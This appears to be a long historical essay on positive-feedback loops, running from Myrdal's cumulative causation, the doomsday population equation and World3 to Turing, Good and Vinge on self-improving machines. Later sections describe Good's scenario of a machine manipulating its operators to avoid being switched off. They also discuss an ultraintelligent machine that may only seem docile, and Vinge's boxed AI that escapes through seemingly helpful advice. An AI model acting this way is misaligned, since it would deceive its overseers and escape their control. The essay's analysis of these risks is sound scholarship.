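Maruyama took much of his economics from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, and cited his 1957 book *Economic Theory and Underdeveloped Regions*. Myrdal had developed the central idea earlier, in *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race relations in the United States. He described a loop between white prejudice and the living standards of Black Americans. Discrimination kept those standards low, and many white people then treated the resulting poverty as a reason to discriminate. If prejudice eased a little, living standards would rise, which would ease prejudice further.

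Myrdal called this cumulative causation. He preferred "principle of cumulation" to "vicious circle", as Myrdal explained in a footnote, because the process could also move in a desirable direction. He considered it a reason for optimism. (The encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Causation* traces the basic hypothesis to the American economist Allyn Young in 1928.)

He compared the starting position to a pencil standing on its end. A push could have effects far larger than itself, and the change could remain, or even continue, after the push had stopped. But the change outlasts the push only if the loop gain is at least 1. If the gain is 0.5, a programme that directly raises living standards by 10 per cent will eventually raise them by 20 per cent, but they will sink back when it ends. A government that expects the improvement to last, as in Myrdal's case, will withdraw its help too early.

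Myrdal assumed the unstable case for his simplified model. He wanted researchers to measure how strongly and quickly each factor affected the others, but he thought a complete set of equations was "far beyond the horizon". He also noticed that some links might change sign. White Southerners might become more prejudiced when they expected Black Americans to advance, even if the advance itself later made them less prejudiced. Poor whites might react with more prejudice even in the long run, in which case the loop would counteract the improvement.

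Myrdal recommended changing several factors, such as jobs, health and schooling, over time, because a sudden, forceful change in just one would probably waste the effort or disrupt the whole system. He called the choice and timing of these measures social engineering.

By 1957 Myrdal was applying the principle to poor countries. Kanbur (2018), in *Gunnar Myrdal and Asian Drama in context*, quotes his view that a change in society normally causes "supporting changes" that push it further in the same direction. In Maruyama's summary, the government of a poor country should give its economy a first kick and reinforce it for a while, choosing the direction and strength that yield the most development for the money. The amplifying loops then continue the development.

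Maruyama left out Myrdal's warning, in the same book, that the state is often in the hands of groups that benefit from inequality. This warning matters a great deal if a small push does have enormous effects, because such groups could then decide where to aim it.

Maruyama also repeated Myrdal's claim that free world trade benefits rich countries and harms poor ones. Kanbur observes that trade has since driven growth in much of Asia, although protection may have helped some countries to start manufacturing. The loop the economists described was plausible, but they were too confident about its outcome.

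### A machine which invents

Near the end of the article, Maruyama suggested that the second cybernetics could help engineers design "a machine which invents". A machine that works by trial and error is flexible but inefficient, because it has no direction. An amplifying machine would develop ideas in whatever direction its first kick gave it. It would be efficient, but it could not change direction afterward.

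Maruyama therefore proposed a machine that combined randomness, amplification and counteraction. It could search widely, elaborate some of the ideas it found, and keep returning to a relevant one and combining others with it. He saw the same combination in creative people, who are open to strange hunches but can work them into a whole. He gave the proposal one paragraph and did not explain how the machine would recognise a relevant idea, which is probably the hardest part of inventing.

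Like a self-improving machine, this one uses each result as the starting point for the next, so a small beginning can develop into something large. But Maruyama's machine feeds back only its ideas. If *x* is how far it has developed an idea, and dx/dt = ax, then *a* stays the same however many inventions it makes, whereas in a self-improving machine *a* would rise too. Maruyama's machine could become self-improving if it invented a better inventing machine, but Maruyama did not take that step, which Good's argument depended on two years later.

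Maruyama presented the inventing machine purely as a benefit. He saw its tendency to persist in its first direction as a lack of flexibility that a better design could fix. Three years earlier, Wiener had warned that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers gave it long after they should have changed that purpose. Maruyama proposed building randomness and correction into the machine, but he did not assign anyone outside it to check whether it was inventing the right things.

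## Population, ecology and human purpose, 1960 to 1972

Maruyama saw invention as a benefit that amplifying loops could produce. In November 1960, the year of his *Methodos* article, *Science* published a paper in which human inventiveness was the source of the danger. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that if the world's population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois who had helped edit the proceedings of the Macy conferences. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

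Crowding usually slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply and then level off. Von Foerster and his students proposed that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. Wiener had concluded that coalitions would never settle down, but he was thinking of coalitions between people with opposed interests. In von Foerster's proposal, good enough communication would make humanity behave like a single player in a two-person game against nature, and it would play better as its numbers grew. People would then live more safely, so the growth rate per person would rise with the population, in a feedback loop driven by co-operation rather than by fear, as Richardson's was.

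### Growth that reaches infinity

Let *N* be the number of people. If each person adds to the population at a fixed average rate *a*, the population grows exponentially:

dN/dt = aN

Bacteria with unlimited food grow like this, as Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains. In the doomsday paper, *a* itself rises almost in proportion to *N*, so growth is roughly proportional to the square of the population:

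dN/dt = cN²

It helps to look at 1/*N*, which is proportional to each person's share of the earth's land. It changes at the rate −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which gives:

exponential growth: d(1/N)/dt = −a × (1/N)

doomsday growth: d(1/N)/dt = −c

Under doomsday growth, each person's share of land shrinks by the same area every year and reaches zero on a definite date, whereas under exponential growth it shrinks by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero. By the paper's figures, each person had about 4.9 hectares in 1960 and was losing about 730 square metres a year, or nearly three tennis courts. At that rate, the share would reach zero by late 2026.

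If *t*₀ is the date when the share reaches zero, then 1/N = c(t₀ − t), and so N = 1 / (c(t₀ − t)). The paper uses a slightly more flexible version:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Von Foerster and his students fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They obtained *t*₀ = 2026.87, *K* = 179 billion and *k* = 0.99, with a typical error of about 7 per cent.

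The population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. With 67 years left it takes about 33 years to double, then 17, then 8, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years. (The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its formula gives about 0.50.) The gain of this feedback loop rises as the population grows.

The exact day was a joke. The figure 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The infinite population was not a literal forecast either, since something would have to stop the growth first. The equation also fails when run backwards, giving a world population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, as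 von Foerster's paper acknowledges.

### What broke the loop

The table compares the formula's population figures with the actual ones. It also shows steady exponential growth from the same starting point, at the formula's growth rate for 1960. Populations are mid-year figures in billions.

| Year | Growth rate in the formula | Population in the formula | Steady growth of 1.5% | Actual population |
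|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1972 | 1.8% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 1994 | 3.1% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 11.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 42% | 76 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

The formula's totals stayed accurate until about 1993, as Gibbs reports, but the mechanism behind them, a growth rate that keeps rising, had failed much earlier. In the 1960s the population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, faster than the formula required. The growth rate then began to fall, and by the mid-1970s it was lower than the formula required. By then the population was ahead of the formula's total, and this lead took about twenty years to disappear, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change two decades late. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of schedule in 1994. Growth is now below 1 per cent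 a year, and the plain exponential curve comes far closer to the present population than the doomsday curve does.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Technology went on improving, but a safer and richer life no longer led to faster population growth. (Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could revive the loop by turning money into researchers.)

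Von Foerster and his students had asked for a correction of this kind, a "peoplo-stat" control mechanism that would match births to deaths and hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The birth rate has since roughly halved, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, although no central mechanism controlled it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to act on population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

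The paper mentions heavy taxes on larger families as one possible method of population control. In 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, suggested an alternative in a letter to von Foerster, which MacEachern found in his archive (*Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, 2026). She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. By her account, people's own wishes already provided the correcting feedback, but bad medicine and bad laws were blocking it.

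The correction is slow. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, mainly because past growth has left so many young people who have yet to have children. The correction may also go too far. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (2026), in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, describes a paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague, who expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056. They think fertility may fall below the replacement level for the first time in 2026, and they found no country where a long decline has clearly levelled off. People's separate decisions about their own families ended the runaway, but so far they do not seem to work like a real peoplo-stat, which would push births back up once the population dropped below the chosen level.

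### Bateson on conscious purpose

Bateson was less hopeful about deliberate control. In July 1968 he chaired a conference in Austria on the effects of conscious purpose, and in August he lectured on the same theme in London. He too began with population growth. Every species must be able to produce more young than it needs to replace the parents, or it will die out. An oak wood with a thousand species is therefore full of potential runaways, which he put in the same class as arms races and schismogenesis. Competition and mutual dependence hold the wood's populations in check. If someone kills off the thrushes, other populations will grow exponentially until they reach a new limit.

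The new stopping point may be a bad one. If only hunger limits a population, the survivors are half starved and their overgrazing damages the land, perhaps permanently. Bateson thought a good correction should respond to something harmless. For example, a build-up of carbon dioxide triggers the urge to breathe well before a lack of oxygen does any damage, and a diver who learns to ignore that urge runs a serious risk.

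He argued that conscious purpose makes people ignore such signals. People are conscious of only a small part of what goes on in their minds, and their purposes help to select which part. Someone who wants D works out that B leads to C and that C leads to D, and therefore does B. Each step may be correct, but in a living system the steps are usually part of a circle, and the person never notices the rest of it.

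Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a population of 100 insect pests would triple every season, but predators eat two-thirds of them, so the population stays at 100. A farmer sprays the field, killing 90 of the insects and all of the predators. The remaining 10 insects become 30, then 90, then 270. The spray killed insects, as the farmer expected, but it also removed the loop that had held their growth in check, so now the farmer has to keep spraying. Bateson compared this kind of dependence to addiction. During Prohibition, he noted, American society kept up its supply of alcohol by producing bootleggers, who then had an interest in keeping alcohol illegal.

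Bateson thought that people had had purposes for a million years but that their power was new. Medicine, pesticides and weapons let them get what they wanted before the rest of the feedback loop could correct them. He also worried about companies, political parties and nations, which he called "self-maximizing entities". He saw a company as made up of parts of people, because a director in the boardroom is supposed to think only of the company's purposes, though he added that mercifully nobody entirely manages this.

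Bateson thus made the pursuit of goals a cause of runaway. The farmer's goal is decent, but pursuing it releases an amplifying loop that does the harm. Wiener had warned about machines with badly chosen purposes, whereas Bateson thought that even a well-chosen purpose would do damage if the person pursuing it could see only part of the loop. He thought people could now wreck their environment "with the very best of conscious intentions".

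### When purpose restores stability

His remedies were humility, love, art, religion and contact with nature, all of which he thought used more of the mind than purpose does. He gave no evidence that any of them had stopped a runaway, and he admitted that almost nothing was known about how consciousness affects the rest of the mind.

The rise in population fits his argument well, since doctors set out to save children's lives and the population grew rapidly as a result. The later fall in the birth rate is harder to fit, because contraceptives are also products of conscious purpose and they helped to end the runaway. Most couples who used them wanted a smaller family and were not trying to stabilise the world's population, so acting on one narrow purpose helped to reverse the effects of acting on another. Some of the correction was more deliberate, and the United Nations still recommends family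 planning and a higher legal age of marriage to counter rapid growth.

The ozone layer is another mixed case. Engineers chose chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators because these gases were not poisonous and did not burn, which is the kind of short path to a goal that Bateson described. Chemists later discovered that the gases damage ozone in the stratosphere, and governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Ozone loss was not a runaway, so the case shows only that people can find a part of a circuit they had overlooked and act on it.

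Bateson could have answered that such people were acting with wisdom, which he defined as knowledge of the larger system. But that would make purpose dangerous only when people are ignorant of the loops. A runaway can also happen without anyone's purpose, as when the wind carries a weed to an island and the weed overruns it. The strongest part of his argument is that modern technology lets people act on a purpose across a whole continent before anyone has had time to discover the rest of the loop.

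### Overshoot and collapse

Late correction is also the central problem in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of the world's future by Meadows, Meadows and colleagues. They built its model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. The model, later called World3, tracks population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources.

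Two positive loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital (factories and machines) produces more output, some of which goes into building more capital. The chapter *The Nature of Exponential Growth* connects every exponentially growing quantity with a positive loop. Deaths and the wearing out of machines form the negative loops, which shortages and pollution strengthen, but only after a delay.

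A delay does more harm when growth is fast. Suppose the environment can safely bear a load of 100, and signs of damage appear 20 years after the load passes this limit. A load growing by 1 per cent a year will have reached 122 by then, and one growing by 3.5 per cent a year will have reached 199.

After an overshoot, a system could swing back and gradually settle, as a well-damped rudder does. In World3, overshoot usually leads to collapse, for two reasons. While the load is too high, it uses up the minerals and wears out the soil it depends on. The capital loop can also amplify a decline, like the sanitation loops in Maruyama's city.

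The book's main run assumes that people go on behaving much as they have. Population and industry grow until resources become scarce, and industry must spend more and more of its capital extracting them. This leaves less for replacing worn-out factories, and eventually they wear out faster than they can be replaced. Industry then declines, and so do farming and medicine, which depend on its products. The population keeps growing for a while because so many people are young, then falls as food and medical care run short. Resilience, a website about environmental limits, dates the fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and the fall in population to the mid-2030s.

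Restraining one loop does not prevent this. In another run, the researchers held the population constant, and the gain of the capital loop went up. According to *The Limits to Growth*, income, food and services per person rose very fast until the resources ran out. The model became stable only when policies restrained both loops and began early. In the last run on Resilience's list, the policies started in 2000, which was too late to avoid shortages in the model.

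### The economists' missing loop

Economists replied that the model lacked an important negative feedback loop. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle more, look for new deposits and switch to other metals long before it runs out. The American economist Robert Solow complained in 1973 that the model had no working price system. Critics also thought that it underrated innovation and the discovery of new resources, according to EBSCO's article on the book. A model is likely to produce a collapse if demand grows exponentially in it and technology does not.

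The book already contained part of an answer. Suppose that a stock of some mineral would last 250 years at today's rate of use. If use grows at the rate *r*, it will last only

T = ln(1 + 250r) / r

years. At 4 per cent growth that is 60 years. Finding as much again adds only 16 more. When the researchers doubled the resources in their model, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead. Prices are not much help there, because nobody owns the air and nobody had to pay for polluting it.

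However, the formula for *T* assumes that use keeps growing, and higher prices may stop that growth, so the formula does not refute the economists. Both they and the modellers expected scarcity to change what people did, but they disagreed about how quickly, and so about whether the change would come before the damage.

The modellers did not think collapse was inevitable. *Beyond the Limits*, their 1992 sequel, calls it the most likely result if nothing changes significantly, and the Club of Rome quotes them as calling the problem of late decisions "real, but easily solvable if human society decided to act". Like von Foerster, and unlike Bateson, they sought the remedy in deliberate purpose.

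Resilience reports that Graham Turner in the 2010s and Gaya Herrington in the early 2020s both compared the model with the data and found the main run a good fit. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the 2005 version of World3 to match the evidence. Their version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, although most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

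This is weaker support than it seems. A world heading for collapse and a world heading for a plateau look much the same while both are still growing, so we cannot tell them apart from decades of good fit. The doomsday equation also fitted the data for decades. Nebel and colleagues also changed the model's assumptions, including the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution does harm, to match the data, so the match is not an independent test.

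Population should provide a better test, since the United Nations expects it to keep growing for about fifty years after it starts to fall in World3's main run. But an early peak alone would not prove the model right. In World3 the population falls because people die for lack of food and medical care, whereas Fernández-Villaverde expects it to fall because fewer people are born.

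## From Turing's atomic pile to Good's intelligence explosion, 1948 to 1965

Von Foerster's equation and the World3 model describe loops in which people or factories multiply. Ten years before the doomsday paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing had asked whether ideas could multiply inside a machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was replying to an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that a machine like Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people told it to do. If she was right, a machine given an idea would respond briefly and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

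Turing then tried a comparison with an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a pile may split an atom, which releases more neutrons, and these may split more atoms. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies away. In a pile above a critical size, the reaction will very likely keep growing "until the whole pile is destroyed".

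Most human minds seemed "subcritical" to Turing, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they received. He thought a small proportion were supercritical, and that an idea given to one of these might grow into a whole theory. He thought animals' minds were definitely subcritical, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

The average number of ideas returned is the loop gain. Even when it is above 1, a particular idea may come to nothing. Suppose that each idea has a 60 per cent chance of leading to two new ones and a 40 per cent chance of leading to none, which gives an average of 1.2. A chain of thought dies out if its first idea leads to nothing, or if it leads to two ideas and both of their chains die out. The probability *q* of this therefore satisfies

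q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

and the solution that applies is 2/3. Even this supercritical mind would let two ideas out of three drop.

In Turing's comparison, the destruction of the pile represents a mind developing a theory from a hint. He used a runaway as a picture of creativity, much as Maruyama later did with his inventing machine. He had no evidence that machines could think this way, and called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

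In this picture the ideas multiply, but the mind doesn't get better at producing them. Turing came closer to self-improvement later in the article, where he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. An experimenter would see how well one such machine learned and then try another. This should be quicker than evolution, because an intelligent experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause and choose a change that will probably fix it. Turing kept a person in the experimenter's role, but if a machine took it over, each success could produce a better experimenter.

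Turing did worry about thinking machines, but for a different reason. In two talks in 1951, he described the danger that people would lose their place to something cleverer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his warning in one of them that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines under control by cutting the power at crucial moments, he expected humanity to "feel greatly humbled". In the other talk, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes in a timeline of early ideas about AI, he expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and at some stage to take control.

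### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann found a similar threshold in machines that make things. A machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it produces. In 1948 he argued that only machines below a certain level of complexity are limited to building machines simpler than themselves. The next year he called this level a "critical size", above which the building of machines by machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

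He argued, roughly, that a machine can build something more complicated than itself. Suppose one machine can build anything it has a description of, and another can copy descriptions. If they are joined and given a description of the pair, they can build a second pair and give it a copy of the description. If the description also includes an extra device, the second pair will have that device, which the first pair lacks.

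But somebody has to write the longer description. Von Neumann had shown that a machine could carry out a better design, but not that it could think of one. Random copying errors might supply improvements, as in evolution, but probably very slowly. He also had not said how fast the process would go. A line of machines that gained one part per generation would pass his threshold, though its growth would hardly be "explosive".

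In 1958, after von Neumann's death, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published his recollection of a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in human history. In mathematics, a singularity is typically a point where a quantity becomes infinite, like the final date in von Foerster's equation. Vinge (1993) reprinted Ulam's report in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thought that von Neumann still meant normal progress, not the creation of superhuman minds. Ulam's report is second-hand evidence of what von Neumann said, even on this narrower reading.

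Ashby proposed an "intelligence-amplifier" in 1956. He reasoned that solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Someone who can recognise a good timetable at a glance may still have no hope of finding it among a million bad ones. A machine that keeps changing until it meets a given condition, as the homeostat did, could make that selection and so multiply a person's intelligence as a crane multiplies strength.

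The amplifier would seek goals, but people would still choose them. Solving someone's problem would not make the amplifier more powerful. To turn it into a runaway, someone would have to set it the problem of designing a better amplifier, and then set the new one the same problem.

### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) centred his argument on that repeated step. He joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in May 1941 and worked under Turing for two years, according to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023). Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men played chess and talked about intelligent machines.

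Good used the word "explosion" in a 1959 report for IBM, writing that one would clearly occur once a machine was good enough to work on designing a better one. The well-known version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. It takes only a few lines and has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
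2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. Human intelligence would be left far behind.

The third step is a little less secure than it looks. The first two establish only that the machine designs better than any one person, but Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive and to need the work of many people. A machine could outdo each of a thousand engineers and still take longer than all of them together to design its successor. Running many copies would solve this, but only if someone could afford them.

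The first machine must also leave room for improvement. Good guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might become ultraintelligent, and that a much more carelessly designed one might need ten trillion. If so, good design can replace about thirteen doublings of hardware. That would leave a designer plenty to improve, at least if the first machine was carelessly designed.

### Testing "unquestionably"

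The main difficulty is in the fourth step. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a machine that scores 120. What happens next depends on the loop gain, the ratio of each improvement to the one before it.

| Each improvement, compared with the one before | After 3 improvements | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as large | 135 | just under 140 | just under 140 |
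| equally large | 160 | 300 | 700 |
| 1.2 times as large | 173 | 619 | 23,738 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, so Good's third step is true in all three rows, but the series in the top row never reaches 140. This could happen if the easy improvements come first and the remaining ones get harder faster than the designers get cleverer. The middle row has no limit, but it climbs at a steady pace.

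The time each redesign takes matters as much as the size of the improvement. In the bottom row each machine is 20 per cent better than the last. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 1,023 years and produce a machine only about six times as good as the first. If each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns fit into two years, and even the middle row becomes infinite at a definite date, as the population did in the doomsday equation.

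Good gave no reason for expecting one row over another. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing assumption in *The Singularity*, where he defends a version of the argument in which greater intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is plausible over some range, but it depends on how hard the problems are, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot settle.

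In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. That would be a very high return on spending, but Good cited no evidence for the estimate.

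Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. This removes its reason to refuse, but if the equipment is costly or slow to build, the rest of the economy becomes part of the feedback loop and can lower the loop's gain.

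The fifth step doesn't depend on an explosion, because a machine that far surpasses everyone has by definition left human intelligence behind. Even a single machine that never improved could be very useful or very dangerous. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for the explosion itself, because he showed that machines that design machines form a positive feedback loop but assumed that the loop would run away.

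### Survival and docility

Good opened the paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He never really argued for this. He wrote that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". Barrat thinks he had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind.

Good also estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good thought the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might instead make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a Keynes,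 £100 million, before seeing it work.

Good acknowledged the danger in his most famous sentence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that writers who quote Good almost always leave out this condition and Good's opening line about survival.

The condition is close to circular, because people would need a docile machine to learn how to keep it docile. Its advice may help them control its less docile successors, but if it only seems docile, they will have no good way to tell whether the advice is honest. Good's version leaves people even less control than Wiener's did. Wiener wanted someone outside the machine who could notice a mistake and step in, whereas Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it.

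Good had been more direct in his 1959 report, writing that the explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why a switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch a machine's "motivation", as they should a politician's.

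Good therefore combined the two accounts of danger. Positive feedback, which he mostly welcomed, makes the machines powerful, and their goals determine whether that power is harmful. If he feared anything in 1965, it was that the process would end in a disobedient machine.

Good seems to have become much gloomier later. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 autobiographical note, written in the third person, Good said he now suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He still believed in ultraintelligent machines, but he thought competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. This view is closer to Richardson's arms race, which can reach its result without anyone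 wanting it.

### What Good took from cybernetics

In the section of his paper called "Communication as Regeneration", Good used "regeneration" in a sense taken from communications engineering, the rebuilding of a signal that noise has damaged. Bateson had borrowed "regenerative" from the engineers in a different sense, as a name for positive feedback, so the shared term is not a direct link between them. In Good's sense, when someone mumbles a word, the listener replaces the actual sound with the word it probably was and remembers only that. This removes small deviations instead of amplifying them, and Good valued it because it saves memory.

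Actual feedback appears later, in Good's theory of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought is a large group of neurons, a cell assembly, that keeps itself active for about half a second. Another psychologist, Peter Milner, saw that without restraint this activity would spread through the whole cortex. Good suggested that a central region of the brain sends out more inhibiting signals as the cortex becomes more active. He called this a negative feedback mechanism and described it as controlling a "cerebral atomic reactor". During dreamless sleep, when the mechanism has little else to respond to, it would promote cortical activity when that activity was low and inhibit it when it was high. Good thought this might explain the slow electrical waves of the sleeping brain.

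All this is ordinary cybernetics, in which a correcting loop holds runaway feedback in check. Good described a control in the brain that gets stronger as activity rises, but he proposed nothing similar for the intelligence explosion. He only hoped that society's first ultraintelligent machine would be helpful.

Good's reference list confirms the connection but also shows its limits. He cited Ashby for the idea that a great many kinds of machine might behave intelligently if they had enough connections. He also cited the British cyberneticians W. Grey Walter, Donald MacKay, Albert Uttley and Gordon Pask, and a paper from the tenth Macy conference. He did not cite Wiener, Bateson, Maruyama, Turing or von Neumann. For the intelligence explosion, he referred readers only to three earlier pieces of his own, from 1951, 1959 and 1962. The first, a book review, suggests that he had at least the beginnings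 of the idea five years before Ashby's amplifier.

Good also knew several of these people. In 1949 the neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club, a small London dining club where scientists discussed cybernetics. Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* quotes Ashby's journal, where he wrote that the club admitted "no professors and only young people". Wellcome Collection's *Bates, John A.V., and the Ratio Club* lists Ashby, MacKay, Uttley and Grey Walter among the first members, and Turing and Good among the later ones. The club also had contact with the American group through Ashby, who demonstrated his homeostat at the 1952 Macy conference, according to the University of Illinois Archives.

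Good's membership gave him every chance to hear about feedback, but it does not show that he heard about self-improving machines at the club. *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) describes a club that applied cybernetics and information theory mainly to biology and the brain, and Good cited its members on those same subjects. Good himself credited other sources, saying in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) that Hebb's book and the Perceptron, an early learning network that IBM had asked him to evaluate, "provoked" him to write the paper.

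| Possible source | Evidence of a link with Good's 1965 paper | What the link concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby, Grey Walter, MacKay, Uttley | citation and shared company | brains and learning networks |
| Hebb and the Perceptron | citation and Good's own testimony | the design of the first machine |
| Turing | shared company | intelligent machines in general |
| Von Neumann | resemblance | machines that build better machines |
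| Wiener, Bateson, Maruyama | resemblance | feedback and runaway |

Ashby's amplifier is a borderline case. It appeared in the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*, and Good cited MacKay's chapter, which directly follows it. Good had very probably seen the proposal, but he did not credit it.

Turing's absence from the list is more surprising. Good had to keep quiet about his work at Bletchley and did not begin to reveal it until 1976. But Turing's article was public, and Zabell notes that Good was careful to credit Turing for the statistical ideas he learned from him. Perhaps Good did not think his argument drew on the article, since Turing had written about ideas that multiply rather than machines that redesign themselves. Conversations with Turing are still the most likely outside influence on the argument, although no document shows who suggested what.

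### Was the model a chain reaction?

A rival explanation, supported by their vocabulary, is that these men were thinking of nuclear physics and did not need cybernetics. Turing wrote of a pile, and Good wrote of an explosion and a cerebral reactor. Von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, wrote of a critical size. Good also knew the relevant mathematics. One of his papers in the reference list uses cascade theory, which describes things that produce more of their own kind, to study how small molecules join into a gel. The same theory describes neutrons in a pile, and Good compared a cell assembly to such a gel.

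This is good evidence about where the words came from, and for Turing it is nearly conclusive, since he drew the comparison himself. It is weaker for Good's main argument, because he never described the intelligence explosion as a chain reaction, and people also spoke of population explosions. The two explanations are compatible, since a chain reaction is a positive feedback loop.

Neutrons are also a poor model for designers because a neutron released in the fiftieth round is no better at splitting atoms than one from the first. A bomb's gain also soon drops as the fuel flies apart. In Good's loop, each round changes the designer, so the gain could rise because the designers are cleverer or fall because the remaining problems are harder. Neither nuclear physics nor cybernetics offered a way to predict which effect would be larger.

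## Self-improving AI as a growth equation, 1993 to 2026

Writers repeated Good's argument for decades before anyone seriously tried to work out which effect would be stronger. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that when Anders Sandberg surveyed models of accelerating technology in 2010, he found hardly any that described an intelligence explosion. Researchers now have an equation for the feedback loop but disagree about what numbers to put in it.

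### Vinge and Chalmers on speed

The name "singularity" caught on after a talk by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought Good's loop would speed up, with superhuman minds creating still greater ones "on a still-shorter time scale", perhaps in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Such growth would be faster than exponential, because exponential growth takes the same time for every doubling.

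Vinge also described how the loop might fail. If nobody could automate the design work needed for better hardware, computers would become very powerful and then level off, and the runaway would never start.

Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the idea's "most disturbing consequences". A machine of the kind Good described would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and Vinge doubted that anyone could keep it locked up. He imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. One day for the guards would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to his escape. Wiener had worried about a driver who reacts too late to avoid a wall, and Vinge's guards have the same problem to a far greater degree.

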